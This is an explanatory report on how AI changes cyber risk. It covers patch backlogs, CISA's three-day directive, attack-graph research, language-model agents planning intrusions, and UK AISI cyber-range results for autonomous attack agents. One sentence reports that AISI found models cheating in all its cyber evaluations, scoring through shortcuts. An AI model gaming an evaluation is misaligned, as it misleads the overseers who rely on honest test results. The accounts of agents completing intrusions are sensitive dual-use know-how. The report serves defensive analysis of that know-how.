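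The median time between an access broker's break-in and the arrival of the next group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That is too little time to advertise the access, find a buyer and agree a price, so the two groups must have made their arrangement before the break-in. SecurityWeek reports Mandiant's explanation that brokers often install the second group's malicious software themselves, possibly through an automated process, instead of offering the access for sale on a forum.

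AI would help access brokers more than the ransomware groups that buy from them. A group with money can already get past the access limit by buying from a broker, so AI would mainly make that access cheaper or more plentiful. A broker gains more because an exploit that works on a thousand exposed servers gives it a thousand footholds to sell. One broker with a capable model could supply dozens of groups that have never used AI, so counting only the attackers who use AI would understate how many attacks depend on it.

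### How long known flaws stay open

Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's KEV list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, though the 43 days presumably excludes the 74% of flaws that organisations didn't fully fix. TechTarget adds that the median organisation had 16 KEV-listed flaws to deal with, up from 11.

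The security firm Qualys supplied more than a billion patching records for Verizon's study. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts "instances", meaning one flaw on one system. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of instances were still open, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million instances, seemed unlikely to ever be fixed.

Abbasi gives a median of nine days from detecting a problem to closing it, while Verizon gives 43, probably because the two measure different things. An organisation may patch most of its servers within nine days and still need 43 to deal with the last forgotten one. An attacker needs only that one, so the longer figure is a better measure of the danger.

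Defenders were as fast in 2025 as before, with the median still at nine days, but the number of instances had risen from 69 million to 527 million in four years. The number still open after four weeks rose from 31 million to 184 million, though their share fell from about 45% to 35%. Some of the growth is because CISA has kept adding flaws to its list since starting it in 2021. Qualys, which sells automated patching, concludes that hiring more people can't close the gap.

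These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an attacker gains from speed. Security Point Break reports that 60–70% of known exploited flaws were still open after seven days. An attacker who took four weeks to build an exploit would find 35% of systems open, so one who took a week would have about twice as many targets. An attacker with an instant exploit would have at most about three times as many as the one who took four weeks. The real gain could differ, because the figures count from when CISA lists a flaw, not from when the fix comes out.

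Configuration mistakes can last longer than flaws in code. Verizon found that suppliers took almost eight months to correct half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions on their cloud accounts. No patch can fix such mistakes, so somebody has to notice each one and change the setting.

### When the people who write the fixes fall behind

Owners can install a fix only after someone has written it. In open-source software, a small group of maintainers often writes the fixes, and AI has produced more reports of flaws than these groups can handle. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how backlogs forced the cURL project to close its programme for reporting flaws and the company HackerOne to close another, the Internet Bug Bounty. Most of the suspected flaws from Anthropic's scans had still not reached a maintainer by November.

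Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that one of the two PHP flaws came up in a security audit in 2024, but work on the fix stalled and restarted for months. Every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs, and the security team feared choosing the wrong one. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code on a server, and the few developers with the necessary knowledge had other work.

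In 2026, researchers at the firm Calif developed working exploits for the same flaw with help from AI, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*. About 70% of websites run on PHP. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the model that played the key role, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*. The PHP developers' decision in 2024 was reasonable given what people could do at the time. Other projects have set aside similar flaws because nobody could exploit them, and may now need to recheck them.

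### CISA's three-day deadline

CISA's June directive, BOD 26-04, gives federal agencies three days to fix the riskiest flaws. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA examined, only 1% of flaws fell into that group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

A flaw can fall under the three-day limit without meeting all four of CISA's criteria. 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, explains that the limit applies if a system is exposed, attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and they can either automate the attack or gain total control. Weekends count towards the three days. An agency that can't patch in time may switch the system off or disconnect it from the internet. If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in, because a patch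 does not remove an intruder.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting these deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, set the same date for its matching rules. Nobody yet knows how many agencies will meet the deadlines. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance does not cover flaws without a patch. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV list at CISA, doubted in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that more than a hundred agencies could keep to a three-day limit, which he expects to apply often.

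More fundamentally, the KEV list records attacks that have already happened, so companies that wait for a listing, as most do, start late. According to Abbasi, organisations fixed only 12.1% of instances in 2025 before CISA listed the flaw, down from 16.6%. Postponing 60% of flaws is also safe only while they remain hard to exploit, and the PHP developers' experience shows how quickly AI can make them easier to exploit. Even so, for an agency that can't fix everything, CISA's criteria are a better guide to what to postpone than severity alone.

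### A model of discovery outrunning repair

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, sets out mathematically what happens if AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Suppose a system contains U undiscovered flaws and people find a fraction λ of them each month. AI multiplies that rate by k. A fraction θ of the finds are real and worth fixing, and the organisation can fix at most μ flaws a month. Unfixed flaws accumulate when

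θ × k × λ × U > μ

Suppose a company has 2,000 undiscovered flaws in its software, and changes to the software add 80 more a month. The company finds 4% of the undiscovered flaws each month, and every flaw it finds is worth fixing. It therefore finds 80 a month and can fix 100, so it has no backlog. It could still keep up if discovery rose by 25%. If AI triples the discovery rate to 12%, the company finds 240 flaws in the first month. The table shows the backlog if the company can still fix only 100 flaws a month, and if it doubles its capacity to 200.

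| | 100 fixes a month | 200 fixes a month |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog after 1 month | 140 | 40 |
| Backlog after 6 months | 594 | 0 |
| Backlog after 12 months | 806 | 0 |
| Largest backlog | 842 (month 17) | 65 (month 3) |
| Backlog cleared | Month 67 | Month 6 |

The backlog eventually clears because the stock of undiscovered flaws shrinks. In the long run, the company can't find more flaws than it creates, however good the AI is. AI discovery therefore causes a temporary surge, and what happens afterwards depends on how fast developers add new flaws. If they added 120 a month and the company could fix only 100, the backlog would never clear. The surge can last for years, but doubling the speed of repair shortens it by far more than half.

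Faghani also models how attackers' speed affects exposure. A flaw is dangerous from the day a reliable exploit exists until the day the owner fixes it. If the fix takes 43 days and the exploit takes 30, the flaw is dangerous for 13 days. If AI cuts the time to build the exploit to three days, the dangerous period rises to 40 days. Even an instant exploit would add only three more days, so beyond that point the length of exposure depends almost entirely on how fast the owner patches.

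The other part of the model concerns spread between connected systems. Faghani borrows from the mathematics of epidemics, in which an infection dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. The chance that a compromise passes from one system to another depends on three things: the strength of the connection (w), how well internal barriers block it (S, from 0 to 1), and the target's backlog (B). The strength of the link is

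w × (1 − S) × (1 − e^(−ζB))

where ζ sets how quickly a backlog makes a system vulnerable. Faghani puts the values for every pair of systems into a matrix, M. Its largest eigenvalue, ρ(M), measures how much the network multiplies a compromise. A small outbreak dies out if κ × ρ(M) < δ, where κ is the overall strength of spread and δ is the rate at which defenders contain compromised systems. Above that threshold, it grows.

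For example, suppose every system connects to ten others with w = 0.2, there are no barriers, and κ and δ are both 1. With Faghani's standard value of ζ = 0.55 and a backlog of one flaw per system, ρ(M) is 0.85 and the outbreak dies out. With a backlog of three flaws per system, ρ(M) is 1.62 and the outbreak grows. Barriers that block 60% of the spread would then lower ρ(M) to 0.65.

Faghani proves the threshold only for the start of an outbreak, assuming that the backlog stays fixed while the attack spreads. The proof applies to the model's equations, which real networks may not follow. The rest of the evidence comes from simulations of 260 imaginary systems, which used no numbers from a real organisation. The simulations ran discovery at up to ten times its normal speed, and backlogs and compromises both increased as discovery sped up.

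The simulations also contradict one of Faghani's conclusions. He says that in networks with a few highly connected hubs, internal barriers can reduce the spread more than faster repair. But in his simulation of such a network, doubling repair capacity left 66% of the systems compromised, weighted by importance, while barriers that weakened every link by 60% left 83%. Doing both left 62%. Faster repair therefore did better than barriers, although different strengths for the two measures might have reversed the order.

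Faghani's model has a bigger limitation for judging AI's effects. In its equations, only known, unfixed flaws create danger, so finding more flaws can only increase the danger or leave it unchanged. This fairly describes attackers who learn about flaws from published fixes, but it leaves out the main benefit of finding a flaw first, which is that a defender can remove it before an attacker discovers it independently.

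### Does AI also speed up fixing?

AI can write both exploits and patches. If it increased the capacity to fix flaws as much as it increased discovery, the company in the example would never have a backlog. Garrity expects defenders to gain more than attackers from wider access to the best models, because defenders can strengthen software before anyone attacks it.

The evidence from 2026 supports this only weakly. By Anthropic's own count, the share of the flaws it reported that had a patch rose from about 6% to 12% between the summer and November. Some of that increase reflects the extra time maintainers had, and the count does not show whether AI wrote the patches. Verizon's and Qualys's figures end in 2025, so they can't settle the matter either.

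Writing patches faster also has limited benefits. Once a fix is public, attackers can work backwards from it to find the flaw, so the risk then depends on how long owners take to install it. AI that writes a patch in an hour instead of a month doesn't shorten that time. Faster patches do help if attackers are already using the flaw or would soon have found it themselves, but they also give owners more to install, and according to Qualys's data, owners were already falling behind. To shorten the period after publication, AI would have to help test and install updates. Abbasi recommends automating this work, which now has to wait for people to approve changes and for times when systems can safely go down. Those delays exist partly because a bad update can stop a business from working, so companies would have to trust an AI system to avoid that.

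The main obstacle to fixing one PHP flaw was disagreement among the developers, rather than writing the code. They had spent two years unable to agree on a fix because the flaw seemed impossible to exploit. The AI-assisted review in August 2026 settled the argument by showing that the flaw was dangerous, and they released a fix on 21 October.

The installation of that fix is the best recent example of defenders beating attackers. By 30 October, they had largely averted a wave of mass website hacks, according to Whittaker. Attackers still breached 25 servers, and on 27 October *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear. CISA gave agencies until 29 October, eight days after the fix and far sooner than the usual 43 days. But that speed required worldwide publicity and hundreds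 of websites going offline, and organisations can't respond that way to every flaw on the KEV list.

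## What do attack graphs show about the way from a first foothold to a valuable system?

An attack graph is a map of the possible routes from the first machine an attacker controls, such as a web server or a receptionist's laptop, to the one that holds something valuable, such as customer records. Researchers have found enormous numbers of routes in the real networks they have mapped, but many pass through the same few accounts and machines. So an easier way past those shared points can help an attacker more than another way into the network. Attack graphs are much better at showing possible routes than at predicting which machines an attacker will take over.

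### Attack trees

The simplest kind of map is the attack tree, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularized. His *Attack Trees* (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top, the ways of achieving it below, and the ways of achieving each of those below that. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) traces such diagrams to an earlier "threat tree" by Weiss.

Schneier's example is opening a safe. A thief could pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination or arrange a faulty installation in advance. Schneier joins these options with OR because any one of them is enough. To overhear the combination, the thief has to listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers. Both steps are necessary, so he joins them with AND.

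If each step has a cost, an AND costs the sum of its steps and an OR costs as much as its cheapest option. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay so that a bribe would have to be $80,000, the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can use threats instead.

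The same rule limits what AI can do for an attacker who always takes the cheapest route. Suppose a stolen password costs $500 and a working exploit for the same network costs $10,000. If AI cuts the exploit's price to $2,000, this attacker still buys the password, and the cheaper exploit matters only where no password is for sale.

### Graphs that software draws

People draw attack trees by hand, and Schneier suggests spending up to several months on one. That is too slow for a network of thousands of machines that changes every day, so researchers wrote software to generate attack graphs. The software in Sheyner and Wing's *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (2004) combines network information with vulnerability scan results. Each box in the graph is a single action by the intruder, and a path from top to bottom is a complete attack.

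*Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs* (Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues, 2005) describes NetSPA, a tool from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In NetSPA's graphs, a node is the state of the network together with the privileges the attacker has gained so far, and an edge is an exploit or other action that leads to a new state. The tool needs a vulnerability scan of each part of the network, the firewall rules and a description of how the parts connect. It then lists the machines an attacker could take over and ranks fixes by how much they would protect.

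Lippmann and colleagues could not get reliable data on how hard each flaw was to exploit, so they assumed that attackers would exploit every flaw they could reach. This assumption is pessimistic because attackers ever use only a few of the flaws that are published. But AI that turns patches into exploits makes it more realistic.

MulVAL, which Ou and colleagues introduced in 2005, brings back AND and OR. *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols* (2019) describes MulVAL's graph as having the attacker's goal at the root, subgoals in between and facts about the system at the ends. One fact might be that a server runs a vulnerable program, and another that the firewall lets outsiders connect to it. An attack step needs all of its facts to be true (AND), but there may be several steps that lead to the same subgoal (OR).

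Both tools keep their graphs to a manageable size by assuming that an attacker never loses anything already gained (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015, *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*). If an attacker may or may not control each of 20 machines, there are about a million possible combinations (2²⁰), and a graph with a node for each combination would be useless to a human reader. If control is permanent, the graph needs only one node for each machine, but it can't show a defender removing an attacker from a machine.

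Another kind of graph maps permissions and leaves out most software flaws. Many companies manage their staff's accounts with Microsoft's Active Directory. In a graph of such a network, the nodes are machines, accounts and groups of accounts, and an edge from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can control the second. If an administrator logs in to an infected laptop, for example, the intruder may be able to act as that administrator on every machine the administrator manages.

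*Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) notes that attackers and administrators use Active Directory attack graphs in practice, while many other attack-graph models are only of theoretical interest. A program called BloodHound draws these graphs. Before BloodHound, attackers relied on experience and rules of thumb, and hoped to reach the most powerful account by chance. Ordinary software, without language models, had therefore already made it much easier to plan a route through a Windows network.

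### Adding probabilities

In a Bayesian attack graph, each node is something the attacker may have achieved, and the edges show which earlier achievements affect its probability. Someone has to supply the probability of each achievement given the earlier ones. The software then calculates the overall probability of reaching each node and updates it when new evidence arrives.

Take an attacker who can get in through a flaw, with probability 0.3, or with a stolen password, with probability 0.4. After that come two required steps, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. All four are independent. Both ways in fail with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the attacker gets in 58% of the time. The whole attack succeeds with probability 0.58 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 11.6%. Now suppose AI makes one of the steps easier:

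| Change | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6% |
| Flaw works with probability 0.9 instead of 0.3 | 18.8% |
| First required step rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 20.9% |
| Second required step rises from 0.4 to 0.9 | 26.1% |

Tripling the flaw's chance of success helps the attacker less than nearly doubling that of the first required step, because a stolen password can replace the flaw. Even a flaw that always worked would multiply the original 11.6% chance of overall success by only 1.7, well below the 1/p limit of 3.3 for a step with no substitute.

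Defenders can also use the same graph during an attack. If they find an intruder on the first machine, the chance that the attack will reach its goal rises from 11.6% to 20%. The chance that the flaw worked is then 0.3 / 0.58, or 52%, so patching it is a reasonable precaution but may not close the route the intruder used.

Finding the numbers is hard, but users of the Cyber Security Modeling Language (CySeMoL), a tool from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, don't have to. *A Manual for the Cyber Security Modeling Language* (Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues, 2014) explains that users describe only their equipment and how it connects, and that the tool contains a general theory of how attacks and defences affect each other. This makes the tool easier to use, but its answers are only as good as that theory.

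### Adding time

Time-to-compromise models use durations instead of probabilities. The durations of steps that must happen in sequence are added together, and where there is a choice, the attacker takes the fastest option. Suppose an attacker can start by getting a password, which takes two days, or by exploiting a flaw, which takes ten, and must then complete two more steps that take six and 12 days. The attack takes 20 days. If AI cuts the work on the flaw from ten days to one, the attack takes 19 days. If AI instead cuts the last step from 12 days to three, the attack takes 11.

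An attack graph with durations can also include defenders. If they find and remove any intruder 15 days after entry, the original attack fails because it needs 18 days inside the network. A faster way in doesn't change that, but the faster last step reduces the time inside to nine days, so the attack succeeds.

*Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) uses a graph in which some edges exist only at certain times, since an intruder can take over an administrator's session only while the administrator is logged in. It works out from this graph where defenders should put decoy machines to give themselves the most time to respond in the worst case.

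### Choke points in real networks

A choke point is a node or edge that many routes share. The best public measurement of choke points in a real organisation is old. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) used eight and a half days of logins from March 2007 to map an organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts, producing a graph with about 4.5 million edges. From 981 of 1,000 randomly chosen machines, an intruder could reach more than 1,000 other machines using only the permissions of people who had logged in.

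An intruder starting from a typical machine could have taken over more than 700 others within a day, even if each login exposed an account for only a moment.

Heat-ray, the researchers' software, looks for small sets of changes that would break up the graph, and an administrator accepts or rejects each one. The researchers compared it with simpler rules:

| Changes to the network | Starting machines (of 1,000) that still led to over 1,000 others |
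|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| One round of Heat-ray | 453 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |
| Remove administrator rights from 167 large, powerful groups | About 500 |
| Restrict powerful accounts to one machine each | About 780 |
| Both of these rules | About 240 |

Heat-ray's first round more than halved the danger with 78 changes. Nine removed administrator rights from very large groups, and 69 stopped automated tasks from logging in everywhere with a powerful account. This is strong evidence of choke points, but they were hard to recognise without the whole graph. The rule about groups changed 167 groups, compared with Heat-ray's 160 over all ten rounds, and still left 12 times as many dangerous starting points, although Heat-ray also changed logins and scripts.

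The organisation also could not close every route. Only 1,745 of Heat-ray's 9,000 proposals were practical, because people needed many of the permissions for their work. The last 41 starting points might have been impossible to eliminate, since important administrators have to log in to some computer.

Lippmann and colleagues found a similar concentration among the machines an outsider could attack first. They tested NetSPA on three real networks of 200 to 3,400 computers. Scanners typically reported flaws on hundreds of machines, but the graph usually narrowed them to fewer than ten "stepping stones" that an outsider would need to get further. Some of the flaws reported on those machines were false alarms.

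More recently, *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) measured "betweenness", which counts how many of the shortest routes between other points pass through a given one. Two steps stood out, with scores of 54.5 and 50. However, the graph had only 48 points and came from a single test, so it is weak evidence of how concentrated routes are in large companies.

Little other public data exists, partly because a map of a real network would help attackers break into it. Dunagan and colleagues analysed only one organisation in detail for this reason. Ngo cites a 2025 report by Atkinson in which about 70% of users in the surveyed networks had at least one route to the most sensitive accounts and systems. If that is typical, most companies have not closed their routes since 2007.

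For an attacker already inside a network like the one Dunagan and colleagues first mapped, a new flaw on an ordinary machine mostly adds one more route to the thousands that already exist. After ten rounds of changes to the network, a flaw that reopened one of the closed choke points could be far more useful. AI-found flaws may therefore make the most difference to lateral movement in well-organised networks, even though those networks remain safer overall.

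### A test against real attackers

Researchers have proposed many more kinds of attack graph than they have tested. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) surveys 70 kinds. In 2015 Sommestad and Sandström could find no earlier test of an attack-graph tool against attackers' actual successes and failures, so they tested one such tool, MulVAL, this way.

They used 199 machines belonging to eight fictitious organisations, with scripts that imitated office workers and clicked on every link they received. Two teams of security specialists from Swedish defence organisations attacked the networks for two days in November 2012, using only public tools and exploits. They took full control of 40 machines. MulVAL had used the firewall rules and the results of a vulnerability scanner to predict which machines this could happen to:

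| MulVAL's prediction | Taken over | Not taken over | Share taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 29% |

The attackers took over machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to take over at more than three times the rate of those it had classed as possible. MulVAL's predictions were right for 46% of the machines. A prediction that the attackers would fail on every machine would have been right for 80%.

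The 34 successes prove that MulVAL was wrong about those machines, but the 74 failures are not proof of error because the teams might have succeeded with more time. In all 34 cases, the scanner had missed the flaw that the attackers used. One missed Windows flaw gave them 24 machines. Adding the missing flaws by hand corrected only seven of the 34 predictions, because MulVAL also underestimated how much control such flaws give an attacker.

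When Sommestad and Sandström counted any level of control as success, the corrected graph included all 40 machines that the teams took over, but also the vast majority of those they didn't. Such a graph shows what might happen, but it doesn't help a defender decide which machines to fix first.

This result comes from one tool, one scanner and one exercise, and the machines had more old flaws than a normal company's would. It is still a serious problem for the method, because NetSPA depends on the same kind of scan, and Sommestad and Sandström cite earlier work in which scanners found only about half of the flaws in a network. The permission graphs avoid some of this problem because they use records of actual logins and group memberships.

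*Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment*, a student thesis, describes a different kind of check for CySeMoL and its successor. In this Turing test, judges try to tell the tool's assessments from those of human experts. Passing would show that the tool's assessments resemble an expert's, but experts can also be wrong about what attackers will do.

### Where the numbers come from

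Even with better scanners, attack graphs would be incomplete. MulVAL's standard version can't properly represent several kinds of attack on network protocols, according to *Extending Attack Graphs*. Scanners also can't list a flaw that nobody has published. If AI gives attackers more private zero-days, a defender's graph will be missing more edges, probably in places where the defender has already fixed everything else.

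The probabilities in attack graphs are often guesses. In *D2M*, Freitas, Wicker and colleagues (2020) built their graphs from real login records at Microsoft and Los Alamos National Laboratory, with up to 223,399 logins. But they had no data on which machines held powerful credentials, which largely determines how far an intruder can go. With advice from experts, they assumed that between one in 80 and one in 20 machines held the most powerful kind. They also assumed that an attacker could always connect to a machine one level above the credentials already collected. The vulnerability they calculated depends on these assumptions.

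Faghani has the same difficulty with ζ, the number that sets how quickly unfixed flaws make a system vulnerable. Most organisations can't observe ζ directly, so Faghani tried values from 0.05 to 2. The overall risk was sensitive to ζ at the lower end of that range. This is better than choosing a single value, but it doesn't show which value is right.

Most worked examples, including the one above, also treat steps as independent. In practice, a company that is careless about passwords is probably careless about monitoring too. If the two required steps succeeded at the same organisations, both would work 40% of the time instead of 20%. The attack would then succeed 23.2% of the time, twice the original figure, although no single step had become easier. Correlation between the two ways in lowers the attacker's chances. If the password worked everywhere the flaw did, the flaw would add nothing,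 and the attacker would get in 40% of the time instead of 58%.

AI could make success at different steps more correlated. Attackers who use the same few models may fail at the same obstacles, and improving one model would then help them past many of those obstacles at once. In the Swedish exercise, a single flaw accounted for 24 of 40 successes, so successes on different machines were already far from independent.

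The largest omission from attack graphs is human defenders, so the graphs show what an intruder could reach if nobody reacted. A longer route gives defenders more chances to notice the intruder, but routes of the same length may differ greatly in how much attention they attract. A Bayesian graph can include a probability of detection at each step, but somebody has to estimate that probability too, and it changes once defenders become suspicious.

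### Language models with a map

Giving an AI model an attack graph should help it a great deal if finding the route is the main obstacle. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. All the flaws were known, and nobody defended the networks. The model had five attempts at each network and succeeded if any attempt reached at least one of the valuable machines or files.

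In their system, Incalmo, the language model chooses among five broad tasks, such as scanning the network or moving to another machine, and ordinary programs carry them out. The model can also consult a record of what it has found and an attack graph that grows as the intrusion proceeds. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks with Incalmo, and on three with the best earlier method, in which the model writes every command itself. Successful attacks with Incalmo took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

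Singer and colleagues then removed parts of the system, using smaller sets of networks:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full system, ten different models | 6 to 9 of 10 networks, depending on the model |
| No access to the graph or the record for the planning model | 1 to 5 fewer networks than the full system |
| Graph and record, but 19 small actions instead of five broad tasks | 0 of 10 networks with any model |
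| Language model carries out all five tasks | 0 of 3 networks |
| Language model carries out one of the five | Up to 3 of 3 networks, depending on the task |

The graph and record clearly helped, but the five broad tasks mattered more. The models could not turn a sensible aim into a long series of correct small steps. They failed even though the 19 small actions were ready-made, so a lack of individual actions was not the main difficulty. Nor was deciding what to do next once the choices were few, since even small, cheap models could choose sensibly among the five tasks.

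The last two rows fit this explanation. An attack might need five kinds of task, each of which a model carries out correctly 80% of the time. Replacing one program with the model would then leave an 80% chance of success, and replacing all five would leave 33%. Real attacks repeat the tasks many times, so the chance would be far lower.

However, the five tasks also helped the model plan, because in choosing them Singer and colleagues had already told it what an intrusion consists of. In the earlier system, which lacked that help, between 47% and 90% of the commands were irrelevant to the goal. Some planning problems remained. Incalmo's three failures were on networks where the model had to infer that a scan from inside would reveal machines that a scan from outside had missed. In other cases, the model found one valuable machine and stopped, although it could have used the graph to find routes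 to more.

Software can also plan attacks without a language model. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson tested four automated tools in six-hour runs totaling about 1,700 hours. Each tool started with a foothold in a simulated network of 56 machines. Lore, which combines fixed rules with a trained model that ranks possible actions, compromised 97% of the machines on average. Caldera, a well-known tool from MITRE, compromised 7%, and the other two compromised none.

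Lore's advantage over Caldera may come from better planning, from having more actions to try, or from both. Caldera's planner puts actions in a reasonable order but doesn't account for how useful each one is. Holm and Helgeson also ran Caldera with 162 actions, while Lore has about 6,000, so their test can't show how much each difference matters. Lore is also their own tool, and they ran it in a laboratory where it had already been used in exercises.

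The two studies suggest that, in networks with known flaws and no defenders, an attacker with the right software could already find a route, so this was not the main limit on automated attacks. Singer and colleagues' results suggest that the main limit, at least for the models of 2025, was carrying out many steps reliably. A model that makes fewer small mistakes would need less help from programs like Incalmo's, even if it were no better at strategy.

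Neither study shows whether an AI system could plan around people who are trying to stop it. Holm and Helgeson recorded intrusion alerts, but nobody acted on them. Lore took over nearly the whole network and set off about as many serious alerts as the two tools that took over nothing.

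## Can AI agents run a whole intrusion without being caught?

AI agents can now carry out a whole intrusion by themselves, at least in a network that nobody is watching. An agent is an AI model that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next without waiting for a person. Completing an intrusion unnoticed is harder. Agents have done worse in tests with active defenders, and security teams noticed them in two well-documented cases on live systems, though it took days.

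### A 32-step attack with no defenders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

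| Model | Results published | Average steps reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

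The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The figures for Kimi K3 and the best US models come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Ten runs are too few to rank models with similar scores, because three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The average number of steps is more informative, and it rose by almost 80% from Opus 4.6, released in February, to the best models tested by July.

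Over 32 steps, a small gain in reliability per step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If every step were equally hard and a model had one try at each, a 93% chance of success per step would give it a 10% chance of finishing, which is Kimi K3's actual completion rate. At 98.7% per step, it would have about a 65% chance, similar to that of the best US models. Real runs are less regular, because models can retry and tend to get stuck at particular points. AISI can't tell from the runs whether a stuck model lacks the skill for that step or can't keep a long plan going.

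AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems and never finished. The later version finished in three of ten attempts, so a model's abilities can change noticeably without a new release.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. None of the three models finished the attack. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of $60 an hour for professional testers. At that rate, twenty hours of human work would cost $1,200, which would pay for many failed AI runs.

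These ranges are easier than many real networks. They have no active defenders or defensive tools, a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure a route to the goal exists. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses one range, "The Last Ones", as a stand-in for AI capability when estimating harm. It adds that the attacker's entry point in that range is fixed.

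AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If testers miss the cheating, they may count an attack as completed when it relied on a shortcut that a real network wouldn't have. In April, AISI announced plans for ranges with monitoring and real-time response, but by late November no post on its site had reported results from one.

### Tests with AI defenders

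Two studies led by the Spanish security firm Alias Robotics tested AI attackers in conditions closer to those of a defended network. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker against simulated networks, first without an AI defender and then with one that secured the machines, watched for intruders and responded to them. On some networks the attacker had to capture "flags", marked items placed on the machines. On others, the researchers counted the machines it fully controlled.

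| Simulated network | Attacker alone | Attacker against an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Test network, 6 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Test network, 30 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence scenario | All 16 machines | No machines |
| Company scenario | 11 of 13 machines | About 6 machines |

The results for the two test networks come from the most effective of three ways of deploying the defender. In the company scenario, the defender also slowed the attacker to about a third of its former speed.

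Detecting an intruder quickly was of little use when the defender responded badly. In the company scenario, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tried alias2-mini, a smaller defending model made by Alias Robotics. It detected the attacker ten times as fast as Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

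*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 contests between an attacker, always Opus 4.6, and a defender with a 30-minute head start. The attacker won all ten contests on a company network, compromising between two and 12 machines each time, but none of the ten on a military network. Changing the defending model never changed who won, so the network's design seems to have mattered more than the defender's quality.

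Lack of time may explain part of the military result. In earlier work, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours in total to completely take over a military-grade network and four hours for a company network. In the contests, attackers had five and a half hours. Balassone and colleagues argue, however, that more time would have changed nothing, because the attackers had run out of routes and were repeating the same scans.

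Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect attack and defence to improve together, since both sides can use the same models. The failure of alias2-mini is a reason to doubt this, because many organisations will defend themselves with a weaker model than the attacker's, or with none. The attackers in these studies were also weaker than those available by July. Opus 4.6 reaches just over half as many steps on "The Last Ones" as the best models do. The researchers also did not measure how much a defender's mistakes would harm a real company, where blocking accounts too readily stops people from working.

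### Tests on working systems

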